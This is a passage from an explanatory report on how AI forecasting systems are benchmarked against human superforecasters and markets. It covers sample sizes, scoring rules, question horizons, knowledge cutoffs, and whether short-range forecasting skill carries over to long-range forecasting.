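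The calculations above suggest a similar wait. By day 50 a model can have up to 1,500 resolved dataset forecasts from four rounds. A design effect of 2.9 would make them equivalent to about 520 independent questions, a little more than the 440 needed for a gap of 0.02.

The preliminary leaderboard, which opens after 225 resolved dataset questions, rests on much less data. Even 225 independent questions would detect a gap of 0.02 only about half the time. With a design effect of 2.9, they would be equivalent to 78 independent questions and detect it about one time in five. At that stage, all of a new model's results also come from one forecast date. The Forecasting Research Institute says that its stability analysis suggests the early results are robust. Dominus's figures do not settle whether they are, because they cover market questions, which the preliminary board leaves out, and a wait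 of 50 days.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries stood above the superforecaster median on the preliminary board, and commentators took this as a sign that AI had caught up. Good Judgment reports that by 13 April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below the median. It called the earlier result "noise in a small sample." A sample of this size would produce this kind of change, although the order in which questions resolve may also have contributed.

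Four entries from one developer were also much weaker evidence than four independent results. They were scored on many of the same outcomes, and related models tend to make the same errors, so luck would have moved their scores in the same direction. The same caution applies to July 2026, when 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board and the top three came from one company, Torchcast. By then, though, the claim had better support. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On the main leaderboard, its tests comparing the leading AI systems with the superforecasters gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.41, and the Institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

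### Bold bets and separate forecast dates

Shared causes also give overconfident forecasters an advantage, as Paleka and colleagues show with their coin example. One forecaster always says 2/3, as if the hidden coin had certainly landed heads. Another always says 1/3, and the last, who admits not knowing, says 1/2. The table gives their expected Brier scores (lower is better). Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, which ranks the forecasters the same way.

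| Forecast for every flip | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but usually comes second, whichever way the hidden coin lands. In a contest with 100 flips, the honest forecaster would win about 4% of the time. With more flips, it would win even less often, because it becomes clearer which of the bold forecasters guessed right.

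Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set of questions about 2025, asked in September 2024. A careful forecaster would estimate each answer under a Republican and a Democratic president and average the two. A forecaster who simply assumed one winner would do very well or very badly on the whole set, and if many systems entered, those that had assumed the right winner would probably come first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Paleka and colleagues think it unclear whether language models behave this way, because the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But even if no model does this on purpose, when many models have different biases, the one whose bias happens to match events will be overrated.

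Using several forecast dates reduces the reward for boldness. If the evaluator runs the coin contest three times with a new hidden coin each time, a bold forecaster has to guess all three coins correctly to beat the honest one, which happens one time in eight instead of one time in two. The forecast dates have to differ, not just the resolution dates. The election can affect both a question that resolves in January 2025 and one that resolves in December 2025 if both forecasts were made in September 2024. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend periods far enough apart that an event such as the election matters in only one of them. ForecastBench's four rounds in 50 days help with surprises that last a week or two, but an election or a recession can affect all four.

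Three dates are not enough when there are many entrants. If eight forecasters each confidently predict a different outcome for three coin flips, one of them will get all three right. Dominus faced this problem when testing 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price that ForecastBench supplied. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecaster median and a system from the company Cassi AI had looked better before the correction, but Dominus calculated that luck alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. Other people had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the tests, which makes these two results somewhat more credible.

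The strictest common correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With 527 tests, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 1,260 questions instead of 440, even if every question is independent. Evaluators can avoid much of this increase by choosing a few contenders on one set of questions and comparing them on another, as Metaculus did with its bot team.

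## Are questions about the more distant future harder?

Whether a question gets harder or easier as its resolution date moves further away depends on what it asks, and some questions get harder for a while and then easier. Forecasts on any one question usually improve as its resolution date approaches. But when researchers compare different questions, forecasts on long-range questions often score about as well as forecasts on short-range ones, because people choose different subjects for long-range questions.

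### Two questions about a price and one about an event

Suppose a price follows a random walk with normally distributed daily changes and a daily volatility (the standard deviation of those changes) of 1%. Rises and falls partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total change over h days is √h percent, or 2.6% after a week and 19% after a year.

An evaluator might ask whether an asset's price will end more than 5% higher than today. Over a week, that requires a rise of almost two standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3%. Over a year, it requires a rise of only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which has a probability of 40%. The best achievable expected Brier score for an event with probability p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.03 for the one-week question to 0.24 for the one-year question.

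Suppose the price also drifts upward by 0.03% a day, and the evaluator asks only whether it will be higher than today. The total drift grows in proportion to h, while the random part grows only with √h, so the expected gain is 0.03√h standard deviations. The probability of a higher price rises from 53% after a week to 72% after a year, so the question gets easier as the horizon grows.

Questions of the form "Will this happen by a certain date?" can get harder and then easier as the date moves further away. If an event has a constant 0.1% chance of happening each day, the probability that it happens within h days is about 1 − e^(−0.001h). This is close to 0 at short horizons and close to 1 at very long ones, so the question is hardest at about 690 days, when the probability is about 50%.

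| Question horizon | More than 5% higher (no drift): probability | Best Brier score | Higher than today (with drift): probability | Best Brier score | Event by that date: probability | Best Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3% | 0.03 | 53% | 0.25 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 30 days | 18% | 0.15 | 57% | 0.25 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.21 | 61% | 0.24 | 9% | 0.08 |
| 365 days | 40% | 0.24 | 72% | 0.20 | 31% | 0.21 |
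| 1,095 days | 44% | 0.25 | 84% | 0.13 | 67% | 0.22 |
| 3,650 days | 47% | 0.25 | 97% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.03 |

A forecaster needs very little knowledge to score well at the easy end of the table. Answering 0% whenever the evaluator asks about a 5% rise within a week also averages about 0.03. The ten-year figure for the drifting price is harder to match, because it assumes the forecaster knows the drift exactly. If the forecaster's estimate of 0.03% has a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, the probability of a higher price after ten years falls from 97% to 88%.

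ForecastBench usually uses a series' current value as the threshold, so its dataset questions resemble the one about the drifting price. A random walk without drift has a 50% chance of ending higher at every horizon, so a ten-year question about it is as hard as a one-week question. But many real series return to a long-run average. Suppose a monthly count of protests is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and tends to close 1% of the gap each day. The probability that it will be higher than it is now falls from 39% after a week to 16% after 90 days and 7% after a year, so the more distant question is easier.

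### What a Brier score adds together

The expected Brier score of a forecast f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the best estimate anyone could make with the information available on the forecast date. The first term is uncertainty that nobody could have removed that day, and the second is the forecaster's own error.

As a question's resolution date approaches, new information arrives and the best estimate changes. For example, when a question asking whether the driftless price will be more than 5% higher in 90 days opens, the best achievable score is 0.21. With 30 days left, the forecaster has seen two months of price movements, and the best achievable score, averaged over all possible price paths, is 0.12. With a week left, it is 0.05. A forecaster whose average score improves from 0.21 to 0.05 over that period has therefore shown no increase in skill.

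For some subjects, no usable information about the distant future exists yet. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to a September 2026 Hindustan Times article on AI forecasters. A forecaster predicting whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next spring can do no better than rely on how often it rains there in spring.

The forecaster's own error also changes with the horizon, but it doesn't always rise and fall with difficulty. A forecaster who doesn't know about the drift and always gives a 50% chance that the price will be higher has a Brier score 0.001 worse than the best forecast's at 7 days and 0.047 worse at 365 days. By the sample-size formula for two forecasters, an evaluator would need roughly 7,800 independent one-week questions to tell this forecaster from one who knows the drift, but only about 140 one-year questions.

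Misjudging volatility gives the opposite result. Someone who thinks the daily volatility is 1.5% will overestimate the chance of a 5% rise. Detecting that mistake takes roughly 160 one-week questions or 6,500 one-year questions. Over a year, the price usually moves by much more than 5%, so a wrong volatility estimate hardly changes the forecast.

Nobody knows the best estimate for a real event, so evaluators compare forecasters with a baseline. A simple baseline is the base rate, the share of questions that resolve yes. On the newer Polymarket questions that Li and colleagues collected, a forecaster who gave every question the base rate would have scored 0.216, while the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the base rate alone accounts for about half of the models' improvement over that score. A market price is a more demanding baseline,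 and it has the advantage of changing as news arrives.

### Models and markets as the date approaches

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark, uses market prices in this way. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collected events from the prediction market Kalshi and scheduled several forecasts for each one before it resolved. At each forecast, every model received the same news, found by a single AI search agent, and the same latest market prices. The published analysis covers 23 models and 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025.

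Yang and colleagues plotted the average Brier score against the time left before resolution. Both the models and the market generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Several leading models beat the market price far from resolution, but the market beat the models close to resolution because traders absorbed breaking news faster.

The models' raw scores were best shortly before the market settled, but their performance relative to the market was best long before then. High raw scores near settlement are weak evidence of skill at short-range forecasting, because a game or an election is often nearly decided a few hours before the market settles, and anyone with up-to-date news can score well. Yang and colleagues therefore treat raw scores at different lead times as misleading and compare the models with the market at each point. They also excluded forecasts made in the last three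 hours from their other results because these mostly test access to current news. All the models got their news from the same search agent, so those forecasts could not show much about the models themselves.

The models' advantage at longer lead times is a weaker finding than it may seem. The models could see the market price, so they needed only an occasional good correction to beat it. GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187 over the whole set, each with a margin of about 0.006, so neither was clearly better. Betting a dollar on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned 94 cents on average.

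The subjects are also narrow, with sport accounting for 76% of the events. Sports markets can stay open during the game, when traders watching it learn the result almost as it happens. The market's late advantage may be smaller on questions that are settled when officials or statisticians publish a figure. Yang and colleagues found that their overall results held when they gave the other categories more weight. But only events whose markets opened early can be included at long lead times, so the mix of events may change with lead time.

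### Why long-range questions don't score worse

Records from human forecasting platforms go back further. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analyzed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions and judge the outcomes themselves. niplav measured the time from each forecast to its resolution, which is the resolution delay rather than the question horizon. The median delay was about four months on both sites. The longest was nearly four years on Metaculus and just over ten years on PredictionBook.

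The effect of distance depended on what niplav compared.

| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts, whatever the question: correlation between time to resolution and Brier score | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Whole questions, by the time from opening to resolution: correlation with Brier score | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Forecasts on the same question: average change in Brier score for each extra day before resolution | +0.0030 | +0.0025 |

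A positive number means that accuracy was worse at longer range. Across all forecasts, range and accuracy were almost unrelated, and the direction of the relationship differed between the two sites. On PredictionBook, forecasts on longer-range questions were slightly more accurate than those on shorter-range ones, and the Metaculus figure was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.81). Only the comparison of forecasts on the same question showed what most people would expect, that later forecasts were clearly more accurate than earlier ones.

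Forecasts made far ahead can score better than those made shortly before the outcome, even if each question gets easier as its date approaches. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election 100 days before the vote, and raises it to 80% ten days before. If the candidate wins, the Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.04. The same forecaster gives a 10% chance that the world's population will pass nine billion within four years, and lowers it to 5% with a year to go. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.01 and 0.0025. Each question got easier as its date approached, but the forecasts made a year or more ahead still scored better than the one made ten days ahead, because the population question was much easier.

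niplav's explanation is that people tend to ask long-range questions about slow, well-understood processes, such as population, climate and the movements of bodies in space. They ask short-range questions about elections and markets. A benchmark that takes its questions from such platforms will reproduce this selection.

The figures for forecasts on the same question show the direction of the effect but not its size at long range. If Metaculus forecasts got worse by 0.003 a day, the Brier score would pass 1, the worst possible value, within a year. The straight-line fit probably reflects fast changes in the last weeks before resolution. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. For all forecasts pooled, one type of curve gave 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook, while another gave 75 days and less than a day. These estimates differ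 too much to settle the question. The small p-values for the pooled correlations are also calculated as if every forecast were separate evidence, although the Metaculus forecasts came from only 557 questions.

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, found a similar result for forecasts that staff at Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, made about how their own grants would turn out. Across the 743 predictions that had come due and that staff had scored as true or false, the average Brier score was 0.217, and Prieto found no clear relationship between horizon and accuracy. About half of all the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and 13% had horizons of four years or more.

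Prieto also suspects that grant investigators, who choose what to predict, may avoid long-range predictions about things that look hopelessly uncertain. A drop in accuracy at long range would also be hard to detect in a few hundred predictions. Almost exactly half of the predicted events happened, so always predicting that base rate would have scored about 0.25. Even if the long-range predictions had been no better than that, their score would have been only 0.03 worse than the average. The investigators also usually scored their own predictions. Prieto contrasts the result with data from the Good Judgment Project, where accuracy fell as the time to resolution increased, and with Metaculus, where it fell less.

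Forecasting accuracy varies enough between subjects to hide an effect of horizon or create a false one. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave models 25 questions in each of six categories, without web access. GPT-5 scored 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports, where lower is better. If a benchmark's short-range questions were three-quarters sports and one-quarter geopolitics, and its long-range questions were the reverse, these scores would give GPT-5 an average of 0.245 on the short-range questions and 0.175 on the long-range ones. It would appear to forecast better at long range even if horizon made no difference.

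Correcting for subject is difficult because subject difficulty varies from model to model. In Li and colleagues' data, geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best category and Claude Opus 4.6's worst, with scores of 0.102 and 0.229 on the same 34 questions. With so few questions, some of that difference is luck, but an evaluator who assigned one fixed difficulty to geopolitics would misjudge at least one of the two models.

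ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid this kind of selection, but how a longer horizon affects their difficulty still depends on the threshold, as the random-walk examples show.

### Distance from the knowledge cutoff

An event can be far past a language model's knowledge cutoff even when the question horizon is short. Suppose a model's training data stop on 1 January, and an evaluator asks it on 1 December about an event on 8 December. The question horizon is 7 days, but the event is 341 days past the cutoff. If the evaluator had asked on 8 January, the horizon would have been 334 days and the event would still have been 341 days past the cutoff. The two tasks are almost the same for a model that cannot search the web and gets no recent facts in its prompt, but a model with good search is making a one-week forecast in December.

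*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) studied the effect of distance from the training cutoff with Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that a language model writes from each day's news. The study used 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions, based on articles from January 2020 to December 2024. Each question resolves on the day its article appeared. Questions from the period covered by a model's training data test memory, and later ones test prediction.

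Without outside information, the models' average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.68% at the beginning of the period to 50.74% at the end, when guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%. The decline was often faster after the knowledge cutoff. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4% a year before its cutoff in April 2023 and by 19% a year afterward. But its true-or-false accuracy fell faster before the cutoff.

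Dai and colleagues then let the models read up to five news articles per question, with a limit on how recent the articles could be. When the limit was the day before the event, every question effectively had a one-day horizon. Recent articles raised accuracy, but it still declined over the years. When the models could read the article containing the answer, accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did somewhat worse on later events. Dai and colleagues conclude that the decline comes partly from an outdated general picture of the world, which a few articles cannot correct. A model can therefore get worse at one-day forecasts as it ages.

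Some of the decline has other causes. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a wrong answer, and two of the eight models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, fell below 50% on true-or-false questions because they refused so often. Accuracy fell faster for all the models after about September 2021, including those whose training data extended well beyond then. Dai and colleagues suggest that text from before that date is overrepresented in training data, partly because more websites now block the programs that collect it. The questions may also have changed over the five years because the news changed.

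The newer models in the study by Li and colleagues show no such drop. Without web access, Claude Opus 4.1, whose cutoff they put at March 2025, scored 0.211 (lower is better) on Polymarket questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.183 on those that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward. A model can hardly predict unknown events better than it remembers known ones, so the later questions were probably easier for some other reason. The other three Claude models had cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026, so they may have read about some of the later events. Li and colleagues did not divide the later questions by time since the cutoff, so they could have missed a gradual decline.

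Comparing a model's forecasts across ForecastBench's eight horizons is fair with respect to the age of its knowledge, because it makes all eight forecasts on the same day. Comparing its one-week forecasts from this autumn with those from last autumn is less fair, because its training data are a year older and a decline in accuracy could come from that rather than from harder questions.

### How many days of foresight skill is worth

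In a 2015 paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues at the Good Judgment Project compared superforecasters with regular forecasters at different times before the outcome. According to a Hindustan Times article, superforecasters 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from events that would not as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. This ability, called discrimination, means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. It is only part of what the Brier score measures, since a forecaster can rank events well and still be overconfident.

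Superforecasters were about as accurate 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead, so their skill made up for about eight months of missing information. Their advantage can be expressed in days only because regular forecasters were less accurate at 300 days than at 60.

Other accounts of the project give different figures. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead, across all four years of the tournament. Tetlock's *How much better can we get* reports that teams of superforecasters predicted events 400 days ahead as well as regular forecasters did 150 days ahead. The comparisons use different measures, and only some involve superforecasters working in teams, so the ratio of the superforecasters' horizon to the regular forecasters'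 varies from about 2.7 to 5.

AI Impacts warns that the result may not apply to other kinds of questions. In the random-walk examples, no forecaster can do better than 50% at predicting whether a driftless price will rise over a week or a year. An advantage like the superforecasters' can appear only where early information exists and some people use it better than others.

None of these comparisons extends much beyond a year. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. He found it difficult to learn much from past efforts because many forecasts were too vague to judge, and the information needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find. That year, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved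 unambiguously (Prieto, 2023).

There is even less evidence on how AI forecasters perform at horizons of several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test that claim rigorously.

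## Does skill on short-horizon questions predict skill on long-horizon ones?

Nobody has yet shown that the AI systems that forecast best a week or a month ahead also forecast best several years ahead. Anyone who uses a short-horizon benchmark to choose an adviser on long-range decisions is assuming that they do. Small studies of human forecasters give this assumption some support, but their results differ. The most direct evidence on AI comes from a 2026 study in which more capable models did better at short range and worse at long range on some kinds of data.

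### Short-horizon scores as surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers face the same problem when the outcome they care about takes years to arrive. A trial of a heart drug may measure blood pressure or heart rhythm after a few months, because counting deaths would take much longer. Researchers call the early measure a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can replace the real outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome. Also, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell them nothing more about the outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, this condition is

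P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A correlation between S and T is not enough to make S a good surrogate for T. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but they harmed patients in some other way. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo.

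In forecasting, Z is the choice of forecaster, S the short-horizon score and T the long-horizon score. Under Prentice's condition, two forecasters with equal short-horizon scores have equal expected long-horizon scores, even if one is a language model and the other a panel of experts. The condition fails if, for example, a developer raises a model's short-horizon score by giving it faster access to news, which helps very little with questions about 2035.

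Someone choosing between two systems only needs the better short-range forecaster to usually be the better long-range forecaster too. If the two abilities are jointly normal with correlation r, this happens with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 80% for 0.8.

The correlation between short-horizon and long-horizon skill depends on which forecasters are compared. Weak old models do badly at every horizon, so including them raises the correlation. Suppose it is 0.8 across all models. Among the leading models, which buyers usually choose between, short-horizon skill might vary only a third as much. The correlation would then fall to about 0.4, and the better short-horizon model of a pair would be the better long-horizon one only 63% of the time.

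In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measures into a "surrogate index", which is the long-term outcome predicted from those measures. They showed that a year and a half of employment data from a job-training experiment in California would have been enough to estimate the program's effect over nine years. The method needs an older dataset that contains both the early and the late outcomes, and the relationship between them must not have changed since.

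A statistical model might predict a system's five-year score from its short-horizon accuracy, calibration and results by subject. Fitting one would require older data that includes long-horizon results, which does not exist for AI because ForecastBench has run only since 2024. A relationship estimated from human forecasters might not hold for language models. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe their field as one with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes."

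### Why skill might carry over, and why it might not

Forecasters need some of the same skills at any horizon, such as finding a base rate, weighing evidence against it and avoiding overconfidence. Someone who is overconfident about next month's vote is probably overconfident about the next decade too. Research speed may also help at any horizon. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in the newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that subjective judgment now seems less important to forecasting than it once did. People often use judgment in place of analysis that would take them too long, but an AI system can do the analysis.

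Other skills matter more at some horizons than at others. Someone can do well on a one-week question by following the news and assuming that current trends will continue. Over ten years, a forecaster also needs to know what drives a trend and what could end it. In the earlier example of a price that drifts upward, not knowing about the drift made forecasts only slightly worse at one week but a good deal worse at one year. A benchmark of one-week questions would barely reveal the mistake that matters most to a long-range investor.

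People often say that long-range questions test "deeper judgment." This claim is testable if it means that some forecasters do better at long range than their short-range scores predict, which Prentice's condition rules out. For instance, among forecasters with equal one-month scores, some might lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon grows. They might also beat a simple program that extends the current trend by a wider margin at five years than at one.

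Forecasts for different periods should also be consistent with each other. If the risk of an event is constant, a 10% chance within five years implies 19% within ten and 41% within 25. A forecaster who gives 10% for all three is ignoring the length of the period.

Any test of whether short-horizon skill predicts long-horizon skill has to use questions chosen before the outcomes are known. If evaluators pick only time series in which a trend later broke, they will reward forecasters who always predict a break.

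### A 25-year test of human forecasters

The longest test comes from Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, which collected forecasts from specialists in the 1980s and 1990s. A few of the questions covered periods of up to 25 years and could be fully scored only in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the answers that 13 people gave in 1988 and 34 gave in 1997.

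Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. The researchers compared people who had worked professionally on each subject with other well-educated forecasters. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "no change" forecaster gives every event a 0% chance.

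| Subject and horizon | "No change" | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear questions, the experts were clearly better than the non-experts at 10 and 25 years. For countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72%, and the non-experts gave 52%. On border questions, expertise made no difference, and errors grew with the horizon about 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear questions.

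A five-year test would have given an evaluator little evidence of the experts' skill at long horizons. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions resolved yes within five years, and the experts did no better than a forecast of "no change." Their knowledge gave them an advantage only when there had been time for more countries to test weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues see some evidence that forecasters who do better early lose accuracy more slowly. The experts' error on nuclear questions rose by 0.03 between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, and the non-experts' rose by 0.05. But this compares two groups on one subject, not many individuals with known short-range records. The questions also overlap. A country that tests a weapon within five years has also done so within 25, so a good early forecast automatically helps the later scores.

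The 25-year result also rests on very few events. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, these count as five positive outcomes, four of which came within ten years of the forecast. Participants spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

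Forecasts about nuclear war illustrate how a good record could mislead. In 1997, proliferation experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions combined, against 0.73 for the non-experts.

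Tetlock and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that the people who forecast calm periods best are also the most exposed to a rare shock. The two groups gave almost the same estimates for the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and the next 100 years (40% and 42%), so their records don't help anyone choose between them.

### What the older records add

In the main Expert Political Judgment data, which Muehlhauser reproduces from Tetlock's 2005 book, experts had a small lead over non-experts on short-term forecasts but not on longer ones. At one or two years, the experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes and the non-experts' for 14%. At longer ranges, mostly three to five years, both groups' forecasts accounted for about 13%, and the non-experts were slightly better calibrated.

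These differences are small and are again between groups. Muehlhauser's main point was that accuracy fell less than people assume when they cite the project as proof that experts do no better than chance five years out.

In a Good Judgment Project chart, also in Muehlhauser's review, regular forecasters were close to chance at roughly 375 days, while superforecasters were well above chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly beyond a year. This is encouraging but limited evidence that skill transfers to longer horizons. The project had identified superforecasters by their results on questions lasting months, and they kept their lead at the longest range it measured, but that range was only about a year.

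Older long-range forecasts can't supply the missing evidence. They rarely include probabilities or a simple baseline, and scoring them retrospectively can produce serious errors. A study of more than 400 old forecasts, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. One 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

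### Near-term accuracy and views on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. If one group had forecast the near future much better, its long-range views might have deserved more weight.

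By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

Participants' near-term accuracy was nearly uncorrelated with their estimates of each of the long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate.

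This doesn't show that near-term skill is useless at long range, because nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet. The Institute could compare near-term accuracy only with long-term opinions. The data could also have missed a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.13.

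Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change was also hard to beat in the five-year nuclear results. Trends usually don't break within a few years, so a forecaster who understands what could break one rarely has a chance to show it.

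AI progress was an exception. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Superforecasters do well on most questions by starting from a historical base rate and adjusting a little, but this method did badly on a subject that was changing quickly. Skill may therefore carry over less well between stable and fast-changing subjects than between short and long horizons.

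The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The Institute can then check whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested whether more capable language models forecast better at every horizon. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared it with forecasting accuracy across up to 30 models.

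Most of the questions asked for a range of possible values, such as a figure that the outcome had a 90% chance of staying below, rather than a yes or no. These ranges were scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Lower scores are better, and unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit, so a wildly high estimate can score very badly.

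When forecasting data from a computer strategy game, more capable models were generally more accurate at the shortest of seven horizons but less accurate at the longest. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. The pattern was similar for US measles cases from 1928 to 1962, where the correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, reached zero by about eight weeks and was −0.41 at 20 weeks.

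These figures limit how well short-range accuracy can predict long-range accuracy. If the same models were tested at the shortest and longest horizons in the game data, the correlation between their accuracy at the two is at most about 0.39 and may well be negative.

A long horizon alone doesn't cause the reversal. Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them, and the more capable models forecast these worse at all horizons. When they replaced the exponential growth with linear growth and kept the sudden drops, the more capable models did better even at the longest horizon, 210 steps ahead. Influenza data, which had smaller peaks, also showed no reversal.

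The problem appears when growth is accelerating and may suddenly stop. Better models recognize the growth and raise the top of their range to follow it, and a longer horizon gives the growth more time to stop. When forecasting Brazil's late-1980s inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

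The effect also depends on how forecasts are scored. On yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. On measles, the Brier score showed little relationship with capability at any horizon. ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, so it could not detect this kind of failure. The result matters a great deal to a hospital planning how many beds it might need, but less to a reader who needs only the probability that a figure will pass an ordinary threshold.

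Merrill and colleagues chose the data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because a trend had broken in each, so the reversals there are weak evidence of how often models fail this way. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season. Telling the models that they were forecasting COVID-19 cases removed the reversal, but telling them about hyperinflation didn't help. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, so the study doesn't show whether later models have the same weakness. Most forecasts on real data covered months, and the longest covered four years.

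Other AI evidence is even thinner. Prophet Arena found that several models beat the market far from resolution, but all the events were short-range by the standards of this question. AI forecasting skill has also failed to carry over to a related task. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten, the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

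### Do people still lead at long range?

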